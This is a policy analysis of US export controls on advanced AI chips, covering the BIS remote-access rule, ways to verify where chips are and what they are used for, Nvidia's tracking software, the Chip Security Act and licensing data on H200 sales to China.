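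The banking evidence shows how checks fail more clearly than how often they fail. A7 became public because it got through the checks for a time, but a front company that gives up when a bank asks for its owners' passports goes unnoticed. The shell-company experiment did measure how often checks fail, but it tested firms that set up companies, not banks.

The comparison with banks suggests that data centers are better placed to do these checks than chip sellers. A data center, like a bank, deals with its customer every month. It sees who pays, how much computing power the customer uses, and whether either changes. A chip seller may see only one set of answers before it ships the chips.

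### Cost, secrecy, uncertainty and lost sales

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect section 744.24 to be onerous. An operator has to measure how much computing power it provides to every customer that might count, across all linked sites. It may have to renegotiate its contracts, and its customers may have to renegotiate theirs. Katten advise operators to obtain statements about how customers will use the chips, forbid resale to restricted companies, and reserve the right to audit customers and cut them off. They also want lenders to check for export control problems before financing a data center.

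These costs are small next to the price of the hardware. Indosat paid about $100 million for 32 racks, so the five racks needed to cross the threshold would cost roughly $16 million. A data center also already has to track each tenant's use for billing. The burden is harder to justify for small operators, because a supplier has to show that it lacks knowledge even when the customer is well below the threshold. A data center with 100 H100s and no linked sites has a total of under 1.6 million TPP, so it can't provide 12 million to anyone. BIS could save such operators a lot of work by accepting that calculation in place of a file on every tenant.

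Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. A cloud company may not want a server builder to know who its customers are, and its existing contracts may not allow it to share that information. The same presumption applies whether the company is unable or unwilling to answer, so an old confidentiality clause could block a sale even if all the customers are hospitals.

One objection to an exception for confidential contracts is that every front company would ask for one, making the exception useless. BIS faced a similar problem with foundries and chose to rely on facts that a foundry could check without opening the design file. For data centers, the equivalent might be an independent auditor who reads the customer files and tells the supplier only whether they include a restricted company and, if so, how much computing power it uses. BIS expects "sufficient information" about the checks, which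 does not clearly require a full customer list, but it has not said that an auditor's summary would be enough.

BIS has also left the rule's scope unclear. Besides the question of whether to add up different tenants, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that BIS didn't define the "significant volume" of computing power that requires an existing data center to get a license by February 17, 2027. The operator must hold the license by that date, not just have applied. WilmerHale's doubts about BIS's legal authority add to the uncertainty. Morrison Foerster encourages companies to address the undefined threshold and the method of adding up tenants in their comments to BIS.

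Some vagueness may be useful, because companies can stay just below a precise limit, as they can under the 50 percent rule. But this is a better argument for vagueness about ownership than about which tenants to include in a total, because an honest operator needs to know which ones to include to comply with a limit.

The last objection is that data centers will buy from suppliers outside American control. They would need chips that fall outside the EAR, because section 744.24 still applies to Nvidia chips inside a foreign-built server. Operators with many Chinese tenants, such as those in Johor, have the strongest reason to look for them.

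BIS responds that the rule only brings rental into line with sales. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", since a company headquartered in China already needed a license to buy the same chips abroad. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says BIS still wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. Katten adds that data centers in places such as Europe can keep buying American hardware for ordinary customers.

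How many sales the United States loses will depend partly on how BIS uses its discretion. It has promised case-by-case review of data centers with restricted tenants, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that most direct sales to Chinese companies face. The operator of the Madrid data center has little reason to change suppliers if BIS approves its license within weeks, but if the application takes a year, the operator may turn down the Hong Kong startup, as BIS intends, or buy its next racks from another supplier.

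## How can anyone confirm where the chips are after delivery?

A data center operator that is truthful about its owners and tenants may still sell some of its servers later, and discovering the sale requires checking on the chips themselves. The methods for doing this differ in how much they rely on the word of whoever holds the chips, from heavily to hardly at all. We can compare them using a hypothetical cloud company in Johor, Malaysia, that bought 10,000 H100s and has secretly sent 500 of them to Shenzhen.

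### Lists kept by the holder

The simplest method is to make the company keep a list of its chips, with the serial number and rack of each, and send it to BIS periodically. BIS required something similar in its Data Center Validated End-User program, which let approved foreign data centers receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. These data centers had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The EAR's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs from other buyers. BIS has license applications and export filings, but these show how many chips sellers have shipped over the years, not how many are in a building today.

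Listing its chips takes a data center little extra work, since it needs to know what is in its racks anyway. But the Johor company can leave the 500 missing chips on its list. The list shows only what the company claimed on a certain date until someone compares it with the sellers' records or with the racks.

### Watching by video

An auditor can inspect the racks remotely through fixed cameras or a video walkthrough. Avellar and Grunewald want each fixed camera to carry a digital certificate that proves which device the footage came from, to stamp the time and place on the picture, and to be in view of another camera so that nobody can tamper with it unseen. In a walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building while the auditor tells them which servers to open, which serial numbers to read out and which codes to hold up.

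The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already watches nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating housings, but these aren't sold commercially. Avellar and Grunewald found an ordinary security camera with digital certificates, though they couldn't confirm that it records time and place. Fixed cameras therefore take some work to set up, although they are cheap to run. A walkthrough needs less equipment but takes up staff time on both sides.

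Avellar and Grunewald worry most that someone could replace the live feed with convincing AI-generated video of a data center. Unpredictable instructions make this harder, but they help less against the simpler trick of showing a dummy server to a real camera. Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video check "Medium", one grade below a visit.

### Going to the building

Before a visit, the company sends the inspectors its export license, serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records and the names of the staff who will guide them. On arrival, the inspectors check that the guides are the people named. (One of the Super Micro defendants allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection of the dummy servers.) The inspectors then compare a random sample of chips with the list of serial numbers, look for tampered labels, make sure the machines run, and photograph what they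 find.

A visit gives good evidence about the machines the inspectors examine, on the day of the visit. But visits take a lot of staff time, and someone has to let the inspectors in. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore reserve them for high-risk exports and cases where another check has found something unusual.

The inspectors don't have to examine all 10,000 chips. If 5% are missing, each random check has a 95% chance of finding the chip in its place. The chance that 59 checks find at least one gap is:

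1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%

If 5% of a company's chips were missing, 59 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, even if the company had 100,000 chips. If only 1% were missing, 59 checks would find a missing chip about 45% of the time, and inspectors would need about 300 checks to reach 95%.

The calculation holds only if the inspectors draw the sample from the sellers' records, because the company could leave missing chips off its own list. The serial numbers also have to be genuine, because dummies with copied stickers would hide the missing chips.

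A cryptographic check is stronger. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key. The inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the signature identifies the chip. A dummy has no key, so it can't produce a valid signature. The check takes longer than reading a sticker because the chip has to be running. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking the stickers first, then using the cryptographic check for confirmation.

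### Asking for a chip back

Inspectors can also have chips sent to them. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the company perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips, by an established courier such as FedEx, to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would examine the chips and return them. If a requested chip were in Shenzhen, the company would have only that long to get it across a border and to the courier. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation or a visit.

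Avellar and Grunewald rate this method "High", although nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. They expect little disruption for honest companies because data centers already swap out chips that fail. In a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, about 0.45% needed replacement each year.

That is less reassuring for the company in Johor than for a very large one. At a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, the Johor company would replace 45 chips annually, so a request for 59 would more than double its swaps. For a company with 100,000 chips, the same request would add about 13%. BIS could lend replacements from a reserve, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, or ask each company for only a few chips and accept less certainty. The replacement figures also come from older chips, so they are little guide to how easily a technician could remove one chip from a newer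 72-chip rack.

The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a replica, or a different chip with the right label. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting the cost by starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### Timing the chip's reply

Putting a GPS receiver in every server would not reliably confirm where the chips are. Researchers have faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that the signals also often fail to get through a data center's walls.

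Delay-based location relies on the speed of light instead. A landmark server, which is a computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. Light in an optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds can have traveled at most 200 km each way:

(2 ÷ 2) × 200 = 200 km

For a landmark in Singapore, straight-line distances give these limits:

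| Where the chip is | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible round trip by fiber | Can it reply within 2 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 25 km | 0.25 ms | Yes |
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 310 km | 3.1 ms | No |
| Hainan, China's southernmost province | 2,000 km | 20 ms | No |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms | No |

A reply within 2 milliseconds shows that the chip isn't in southern China, but not whether it is in Singapore, Johor or the Indonesian island of Batam. If BIS had licensed the chip for a particular building in Singapore, someone would still have to visit to confirm it was there.

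A smuggler in Shenzhen couldn't pass the check by using a better cable. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, a signal would take 17 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. The landmark in Singapore could accept any reply within 13 milliseconds and still rule out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, which leaves ample time for slow connections in Malaysia.

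The time a chip's reply takes to reach a landmark shows only the maximum distance between them. In an IAPS example using real network measurements and a landmark in Osaka, a signal from Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so the chip is within 933 km and almost certainly not in China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, so the chip could be anywhere within 4,848 km, including Tokyo. A holder can delay a signal but can't make it travel faster than light, which is why *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls timing "one-sided evidence". A workable rule would have to make the owner prove that a chip is near an approved landmark, because a slow reply can't prove that it is in China.

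The method is weaker close to a restricted country. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a chip that replies to a landmark on Taiwan's west coast within 2 milliseconds could still be on the mainland. Private cables are also a bigger problem over short distances. IAPS considers a chip in the Russian city of Kaliningrad that is supposed to be in Gdansk, Poland, about 100 km away. The holder could make the chip seem closer to Gdansk than it is by renting an unused fiber between the two cities, which IAPS roughly estimates would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month.

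More landmarks give a more precise location. An unsigned design document, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites research that located machines in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks, and recommends placing them densely near sensitive borders. IAPS thinks several dozen landmarks worldwide would be enough to check only whether a chip is outside the restricted countries.

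In the unsigned design, each landmark times about 20 replies and keeps the fastest, since congestion can only slow a signal down. The system raises an alarm only if the results stay suspicious for hours or days. Most AI chips can't run the exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server relays the messages. The design has to prevent that processor from signing on the chip's behalf. Otherwise, a server in Johor could reply in place of a chip that had been moved elsewhere.

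Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' built-in software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS earlier expected that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million in total. Both estimates are far less than the $2.5 billion that Company-1 alone spent on servers.

Estimates of how soon the method could work also differ. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates it as highly feasible but two to four years away, while Avellar and Grunewald think it would take about one year. Developers already have a rudimentary version working on H100s.

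The chip's signing key may be the weakest point. If somebody extracts it from a chip in Shenzhen, a computer in Singapore can sign replies in the chip's name, and every measurement will indicate that the chip is in Singapore. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that people with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose recognizing each chip by its physical quirks instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. An attacker could also break into a landmark and make it report false times, so comparing times from several landmarks is safer.

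### Chips that never reply

Timing a chip's replies can confirm its location only if it replies, and the 500 chips in Shenzhen need not reply. BIS will notice missing replies only if it knows that the chips exist and when they should reply. It therefore needs a register of each chip's serial number, owner and approved location.

A chip register would work much like the one for mobile phones. Every phone has a unique number, and the network can refuse to connect a phone that has been reported stolen by its owner. A chip register would also give inspectors a list that the holder didn't write, which they would need at Megaspeed, for example.

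The first entries would be fairly reliable because only a few companies design advanced chips, and they can record each one as it leaves the factory. Later entries would depend on owners and resellers reporting each sale, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that foreign resellers and governments would all cooperate. A register would therefore still rely partly on the holder's word. An owner could also report diverted chips as broken. But if the Johor company claimed that 500 of its 10,000 chips had failed in a year, its failure rate would be 11 times that of the American supercomputing center, and BIS could ask to see the broken chips.

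Even with a register, a chip can't reply to a location check while it is on a plane or in a box. Smugglers typically divert chips in transit, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports. In the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly left for China without ever running at Company-1.

A deadline for switching on servers would shorten the blind period after delivery. If BIS had required Company-1 to switch on every server within 60 days of delivery, servers delivered in mid-May 2025 would have been overdue by mid-July, about a month before Super Micro's audit. The deadline wouldn't have recovered them, but Super Micro could have stopped shipping more. Honest buyers would also miss some deadlines, for instance when a new building is still waiting for electricity. They would need a way to get an extension, and an inspector might have to check the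 boxes in person.

Some chips that haven't been diverted will also fail to respond after installation. Data centers normally block unexpected messages from outside, so owners would have to let the landmarks' messages through. A bank or a defense contractor may keep its servers off the internet, and those chips would have to be checked through visits or return requests instead.

### Nvidia's tracking software

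In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring large groups of chips. It tracks power use, temperature and errors, and estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that the estimate is about as accurate as guessing a computer's location from its internet address.

The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, is free, and anyone can inspect the code of the program that customers install. Its cryptographic check of a chip's integrity works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, according to daily.dev's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*. The check therefore doesn't cover the H100s and H200s involved in most of the American smuggling cases.

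On November 30, 2026, days before its chief executive testified in the Senate, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. They will have to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. Nvidia also said it would keep checking chips at customers' sites after shipment.

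Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). The consequence of refusing matters most. Nvidia could stop selling chips to a company that doesn't install the software, but that would do little to deter a front company that never planned to order again.

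Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported at least 136,000 by November 2025. The requirement is meant for neoclouds outside the United States, such as Megaspeed, and regular replies from its chips would have shown where they were, which three governments are still investigating. The requirement wouldn't have covered Hao Global or Janford Realtor, which were American companies and didn't claim to run clouds.

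### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification for advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. Besides location verification, that version would require chip makers to report credible information about diversion and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

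*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the Senate had added the bill to its version of the annual defense bill. On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to keep it in the final text. He was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. As of December 4 the measure was not yet law, and Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

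The House committee's version required "location verification", using whatever techniques were feasible and appropriate when the bill became law. Eastland describes the final version as requiring a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring" that can prevent diversion. If BIS lets companies choose between the two, some may choose inventory monitoring. If that means a list kept by the holder, it is the easiest of these methods to cheat. BIS could prevent this by requiring the inventory to include a signed reply from each running chip.

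### Security, suspicion and sales

In August 2025 Nvidia objected to proposals for switches that could remotely disable exported chips. It said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). A location check only requires the chip to sign a number and send it back, which doesn't give anyone the power to turn the chip off or read its data. IAPS describes the method as a way for owners to make claims that others can verify, rather than a way to spy on owners.

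The objection has some basis, because any new software on a chip can contain mistakes that an attacker could exploit. IAPS itself discusses a possible next step, in which a chip that can't prove its location would slow down or stop working. A network fault or a successful attack on the landmarks could then shut down a law-abiding hospital's servers. If Congress only wants to find missing chips, it could rule out remote shutdown in the law.

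Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star. The only lawful sales this suspicion could reduce are those of the weaker chips Nvidia may still sell in China, which brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026. Location checks are least useful for those chips, because a reply from China would confirm only that they were where BIS had allowed them to go. Congress could therefore exempt them without weakening enforcement much.

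Buyers outside the United States may not want an American company to monitor their machines. Nvidia can use a timed reply to work out roughly which region a chip is in, but the seller usually knows that already. Fleet Intelligence also collects other data, including how hard the chips are working, which a customer might reasonably consider a business secret. Nvidia could address this concern by offering the location check separately.

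Eastland reports that an industry group including Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's software has since weakened that argument, although it may not work against smugglers even if it works for willing customers. IAPS also thinks tracking could increase sales, because a government that can check where chips are has less need to restrict whole countries. Malaysia and Singapore would be obvious places to try this. Most buyers there now need a license, and BIS could approve one faster for a company whose chips respond to location checks on time.

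### What arms and nuclear inspectors learned

Governments that export weapons have the same problem. In 2012 a press photograph from Syria showed a Swiss-made hand grenade. Switzerland had sold the batch to the United Arab Emirates, which had passed some of the grenades to Jordan. After that, Switzerland reserved the right to visit foreign buyers and check that the weapons were still there. Germany decided on similar checks in 2015 and carried out its first in India in 2017.

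The grenades came to light because a photographer happened to be there, and reporters have found many of the diverted chips in a similar way. The visits that followed depend on the buyer's agreement, which the exporting government can make a condition of the sale. Chip sellers can do the same, and an honest buyer has little reason to object. The condition is easier to enforce against an army that will want spare parts than against a shell company that can disappear.

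Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked the sites and material that a government had declared. Iraq accepted those inspections while running a secret nuclear weapons program, which the agency failed to detect. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the failure partly to the agency's mechanical, site-by-site approach. The IAEA later began to assess everything it could learn about a country's nuclear activities and to adapt its inspections accordingly.

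An inspector who visits only the Johor company's declared data center could make the same mistake. Every chip there may be genuine while the missing 500 run somewhere the company has never mentioned. Customs data, electricity use and tips from former employees can suggest where else to look.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI chips to the fissile material in nuclear weapons and want states to track both. Chips are easier to track in one respect, because a buyer like the Johor company can't make its own H100s. Iraq could produce nuclear material that inspectors had never counted, but every H100 came from a factory that could have recorded its serial number. A register that starts at the factory would therefore include the 500 chips in Shenzhen even if the company never declared them.

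## How can anyone confirm what the chips are used for?

Even if all 10,000 of the Johor company's H100s are in their racks and reply to every location check on time, the replies show only where the chips are, not what programs they are running. A chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether it is training a model to recommend shoes or to find targets in satellite images.

In December 2025 Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese tenders and academic papers and found H200s used or sought for very different purposes, according to NDTV's *Explained* (2025). Researchers from several universities and a state-backed laboratory had used four of the chips to train a model that detects AI-generated images. The Chinese air force's medical university wanted eight for a language-model project in medical AI and biosurveillance, though a civilian health agency could want the same model.

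A data center can switch a rack to a different job without moving anything. A buyer can also put chips to a restricted use by connecting them, even if each chip was legal to sell individually. In July 2025 John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, cited reports that the Chinese technology group Tencent had trained a model on Nvidia's weaker H20 chips. He argued that the model had probably required a cluster powerful enough to count as a supercomputer under US rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*.

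Some of the most dangerous uses may need little computing power. Avellar and Grunewald warn that this could be true of developing weapons of mass destruction, so a determined group might get enough chips at home or from smugglers. They regard checks on use as one layer of enforcement, not the main safeguard.

### Declarations and the customer's line of business

The cheapest check is to ask the customer. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, the customer declares its line of business, what work it plans to do and where, and acknowledges the prohibited uses. An accredited auditor with local expertise then compares the declaration with company registers, annual reports and financial statements. For example, a small biology laboratory that wants an unusually large amount of computing power would have to explain why.

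This would have caught Janford Realtor, the Florida real estate company that ordered supercomputers. It might also have raised questions about ALX Solutions, the California company whose owners face smuggling charges. Morrison Foerster reports that ALX was formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips in the case. According to the complaint, ALX sold to companies with no apparent history of using such chips and no infrastructure to run them.

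But a front company can choose a suitable line of business. OBON, the Thai company that allegedly passed Super Micro's servers on to China, had a public AI project that could explain large orders. Avellar and Grunewald rate the check "Low" for this reason, and would use it mainly where the risk of diversion is low or alongside other checks. They also suggest limiting it to customers above a threshold to spare others the paperwork, although this would miss small but dangerous projects.

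A declaration can still matter in court, because a customer's written description of its project is evidence of what the provider knew. Since May 2025, BIS has held that Americans who help train AI models may need a license if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for a company headquartered in an embargoed country.

### Counting operations

A cloud provider can also measure how much work each customer's chips do. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers calculate this from their records, compare it with the hours they billed, and report it to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. The formula is:

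operations = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Take a customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, and runs them at 40% utilization. On 16-bit values, an H100's peak speed is about 989.5 trillion operations per second:

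989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁴ operations

The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of certain unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. At this rate, the cluster would take about eight years to perform that many operations, so an auditor could be confident that the customer had not trained such a model on these chips in a month.

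The auditor would not know what the customer had done instead. It could have trained one medium-sized language model, run thousands of small experiments, answered questions from a chatbot's users or simulated the airflow around a wing.

The total is also inexact. If the provider can't measure utilization, it has to assume a figure or estimate one from the electricity the chips used. A total based on 40% utilization would halve if the true figure were 20% and grow by half if it were 60%. The auditor also needs to know whether the chips worked on 16-bit or 8-bit values, because their peak speed is different for each.

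A customer can hide the size of a project by renting 250 chips from each of four providers, so that each reports only a quarter of the total. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. They rate these audits "Medium". A dishonest provider could leave a customer out of both its usage logs and its bills, but it would find it harder to explain the electricity that customer used.

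BIS based the 12 million threshold in the remote access rule on total processing performance (TPP), which measures the chips' capacity rather than how many operations they perform. 1,000 H100s therefore exceed the threshold even if they are never used, while 700 fall below it. But 700 chips running at 40% utilization for a year would perform about 8.7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than eight times as many as 1,000 chips would in a month at the same utilization. A capacity limit is easier to check because the auditor only has to count chips, but it doesn't limit how long a customer can use them.

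### What H200 buyers have to promise

The licensed sales of H200s to China are the largest test of whether the US government can make a sale depend on how the chips are used. Critics doubted from the start that it should try. Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military* reports that in December 2025 two Democrats in Congress pointed out that the Justice Department had recently called such chips "integral to modern military applications".

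BIS set the conditions in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and moves less than 6,500 gigabytes per second to and from memory. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The company that applies for the license, such as Nvidia, has to certify that the sale meets the conditions, but it gets much of the information from the buyer:

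| Condition | Who supplies the information | Outside check required before export |
|---|---|---|
| The chip performs as the application describes. | Exporter | An independent US laboratory tests a sample from the shipment. |
| Exports of the chip to China and Macau provide no more than half as much computing power as sales to US customers. | Exporter | None specified |
| The chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses, and no company on the Entity List takes part in the sale or gets remote access. | Exporter, partly from the buyer | None specified |
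| The buyer screens the people and companies that use the chips remotely. | Buyer | None specified |
| BIS receives a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. | Buyer or another party to the sale | None specified |
| A buyer that rents out computing power will not pass on models trained on the chips to undisclosed users. | Buyer | None specified |

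The exporter must show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers. The laboratory that tests the chips must have no financial stake in the sale and no controlling owner in an embargoed country. These are strong safeguards, but the laboratory tests only a chip's speed and memory and doesn't check how it is used. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but doesn't say how it would confirm what a buyer in China does with its chips.

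The promise about trained models is unusual because it covers what the chips produce. On a plain reading, it would stop a cloud company from publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s, since anyone could download them. BIS also forbids the company from giving barred users remote access to "any algorithm" trained on the chips. If that includes a public chatbot, the company would have to keep out every user who works for a barred organization, even though a Chinese officer can open an account from home like anyone else.

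The policy doesn't cover Chinese companies' data centers outside China, so exports to them still face a presumption of denial. This complicates verification, because BIS inspected Megaspeed in Singapore with the company's agreement, while an inspection in China would depend on a government that has warned Nvidia against tracking features.

### What the licensing data show

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the license applications for Nvidia's and AMD's chips from December 2025 through May 2026. The companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, or about 26% (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*).

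An H200 is about as fast as an H100 by BIS's measure, and an MI325X is about a third faster. If the companies had shipped all the approved chips, the buyers' promises about use would therefore have covered at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for all the chips smugglers diverted to China in the three years through 2025.

Four of the approved buyers are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies: Tencent with 150,000 chips, Alibaba with 75,000, the search company Baidu with 43,000 and the carmaker BYD with 4,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Together they account for:

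272,000 ÷ 879,868 ≈ 31%

Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the national security risk. The department replied that it was following the January rule, which it said had added significant security requirements. The approvals don't by themselves break that rule, because BIS uses its own definition of a military end user rather than the Pentagon's list. But companies with so many kinds of business are the hardest to check. Tencent, for example, could use the same chips for video games, its own models or its cloud customers.

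The data also show that a company's line of business is weak evidence of how it will use its chips. Mathur reports that DiDi, a ride-hailing company, was approved for 24,780 Nvidia chips and 75,000 AMD chips, together more than Alibaba's approved total. DiDi develops self-driving cars, which could explain a large order, but an auditor would need to see its plans to judge whether that work requires so many chips.

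The conditions have hardly been tested. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. The committee's data list the orders from Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and DiDi as approved but "not shipped", and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The approvals show what BIS was willing to allow, but not how Chinese companies use licensed chips.

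### A university that bought and rented

Some H200s reached a buyer that BIS would almost certainly have refused a license. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought two of them for its management school from a Chinese supplier, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology. Reuters found the purchase in the university's procurement records, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). The university does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. It has been on the Entity List since 2001, and since 2019 BIS's policy has been to deny it licenses in most circumstances.

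The price was 874,700 yuan. Outlook India's *Nvidia H200 Chips in China* and 72news.ru's *Си Цзиньпин предупредил об отсутствии пространства для независимости Тайваня* (2026) both give this as $123,000, which seems too low. 72news.ru converts another of the university's contracts, for 441,700 yuan, to $66,300, a rate of about 6.66 yuan to the dollar. At that rate the two chips cost:

874,700 ÷ 6.66 ≈ $131,000

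The lower figure implies a rate of about 7.1 yuan to the dollar, so it may come from an out-of-date exchange rate.

The university got more computing power by renting. In 2026 it signed five contracts with Chinese companies for access to Nvidia chips. Under two of them, its cybersecurity school rented servers with eight H200s each for seven months, to fine-tune AI models and train them by trial and error. Another institute paid 375,000 yuan for computing services that required at least 24 A100s, for simulations of structures and fluids. Engineers use such simulations to design bridges, airliners and missiles, so even if the stated purpose is true, it doesn't show which of these the institute was working on.

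An audit of computing power would probably have missed these contracts. At 40% utilization, eight H200s would do about 5.7 × 10²² operations in seven months, or 6% of what the 1,000-chip cluster does in one month. A reporting threshold low enough to include them would also include many ordinary university departments.

The records contain little information about where the suppliers got their chips. They were probably not licensed H200s, at least in the cybersecurity school's January contracts. In May, Reuters reported that about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s but had received none, according to Outlook India. The ban on remote access for listed organizations is a condition of the licenses, so a company that got its chips some other way never had to agree to it.

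Reuters found similar purchases and rentals in 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026. These records are among the best public evidence of who uses restricted chips in China, but US law does not require the universities to publish them, and the universities could stop if the records attract too much attention.

### The exemption for recommender systems

In the remote access rule, BIS made one exemption depend entirely on use. Suppose a Chinese shopping company rents 1,000 H100s at the data center near Madrid, which puts it above the threshold. A supplier would normally need a license to send the data center more chips. But the new requirement doesn't apply if the shopping company uses its computing power only for a "commercial recommender system" and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Under the definition Holland & Knight quote, the system must be designed and used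 only to sort or recommend what a business offers its users, based on such things as their past purchases.

The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business. But if the shopping company's engineers use the chips at night to train a chatbot, the exemption no longer applies and the data center needs a license. The tenant, the chips and the building are the same as before, and the number of operations may be too.

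Lawyers also describe the limits of the exemption differently. WilmerHale says it excludes systems designed or used to generate new content. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes a broader exclusion, covering systems that incorporate generative models. If the shopping company used a language model to read product reviews but showed its customers only a ranked list of shoes, the system might qualify for the exemption under the first description but not the second.

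The data center can look for signs that the use has changed. Demand for recommendations rises and falls with the number of people shopping, while a large training run can keep the chips busy day and night for weeks. But the company also has to retrain its recommender periodically, so a week of constant activity would justify questions but wouldn't prove a violation. Without access to the programs, the data center mostly has to rely on the company's word.

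### Trade secrets and privacy

An auditor could learn much more by reading the customer's programs and data. These might include a hospital's patient scans or a drug company's formulas for compounds it has not yet patented. Cloud customers often encrypt such material so that even the provider can't read it. They would have to give the auditor the keys, and anyone who stole the auditor's copy would have the secrets too.

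Even a total count of operations can be sensitive, because a rival that learned an AI company's count had risen tenfold in three months could guess that a new model was on the way. Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of computing power "Relatively Invasive" and would limit them to large customers in places with a high risk of forbidden use. Morrison Foerster suggest that providers keep access logs, which reveal somewhat more because they record who used the chips, when, and from where.

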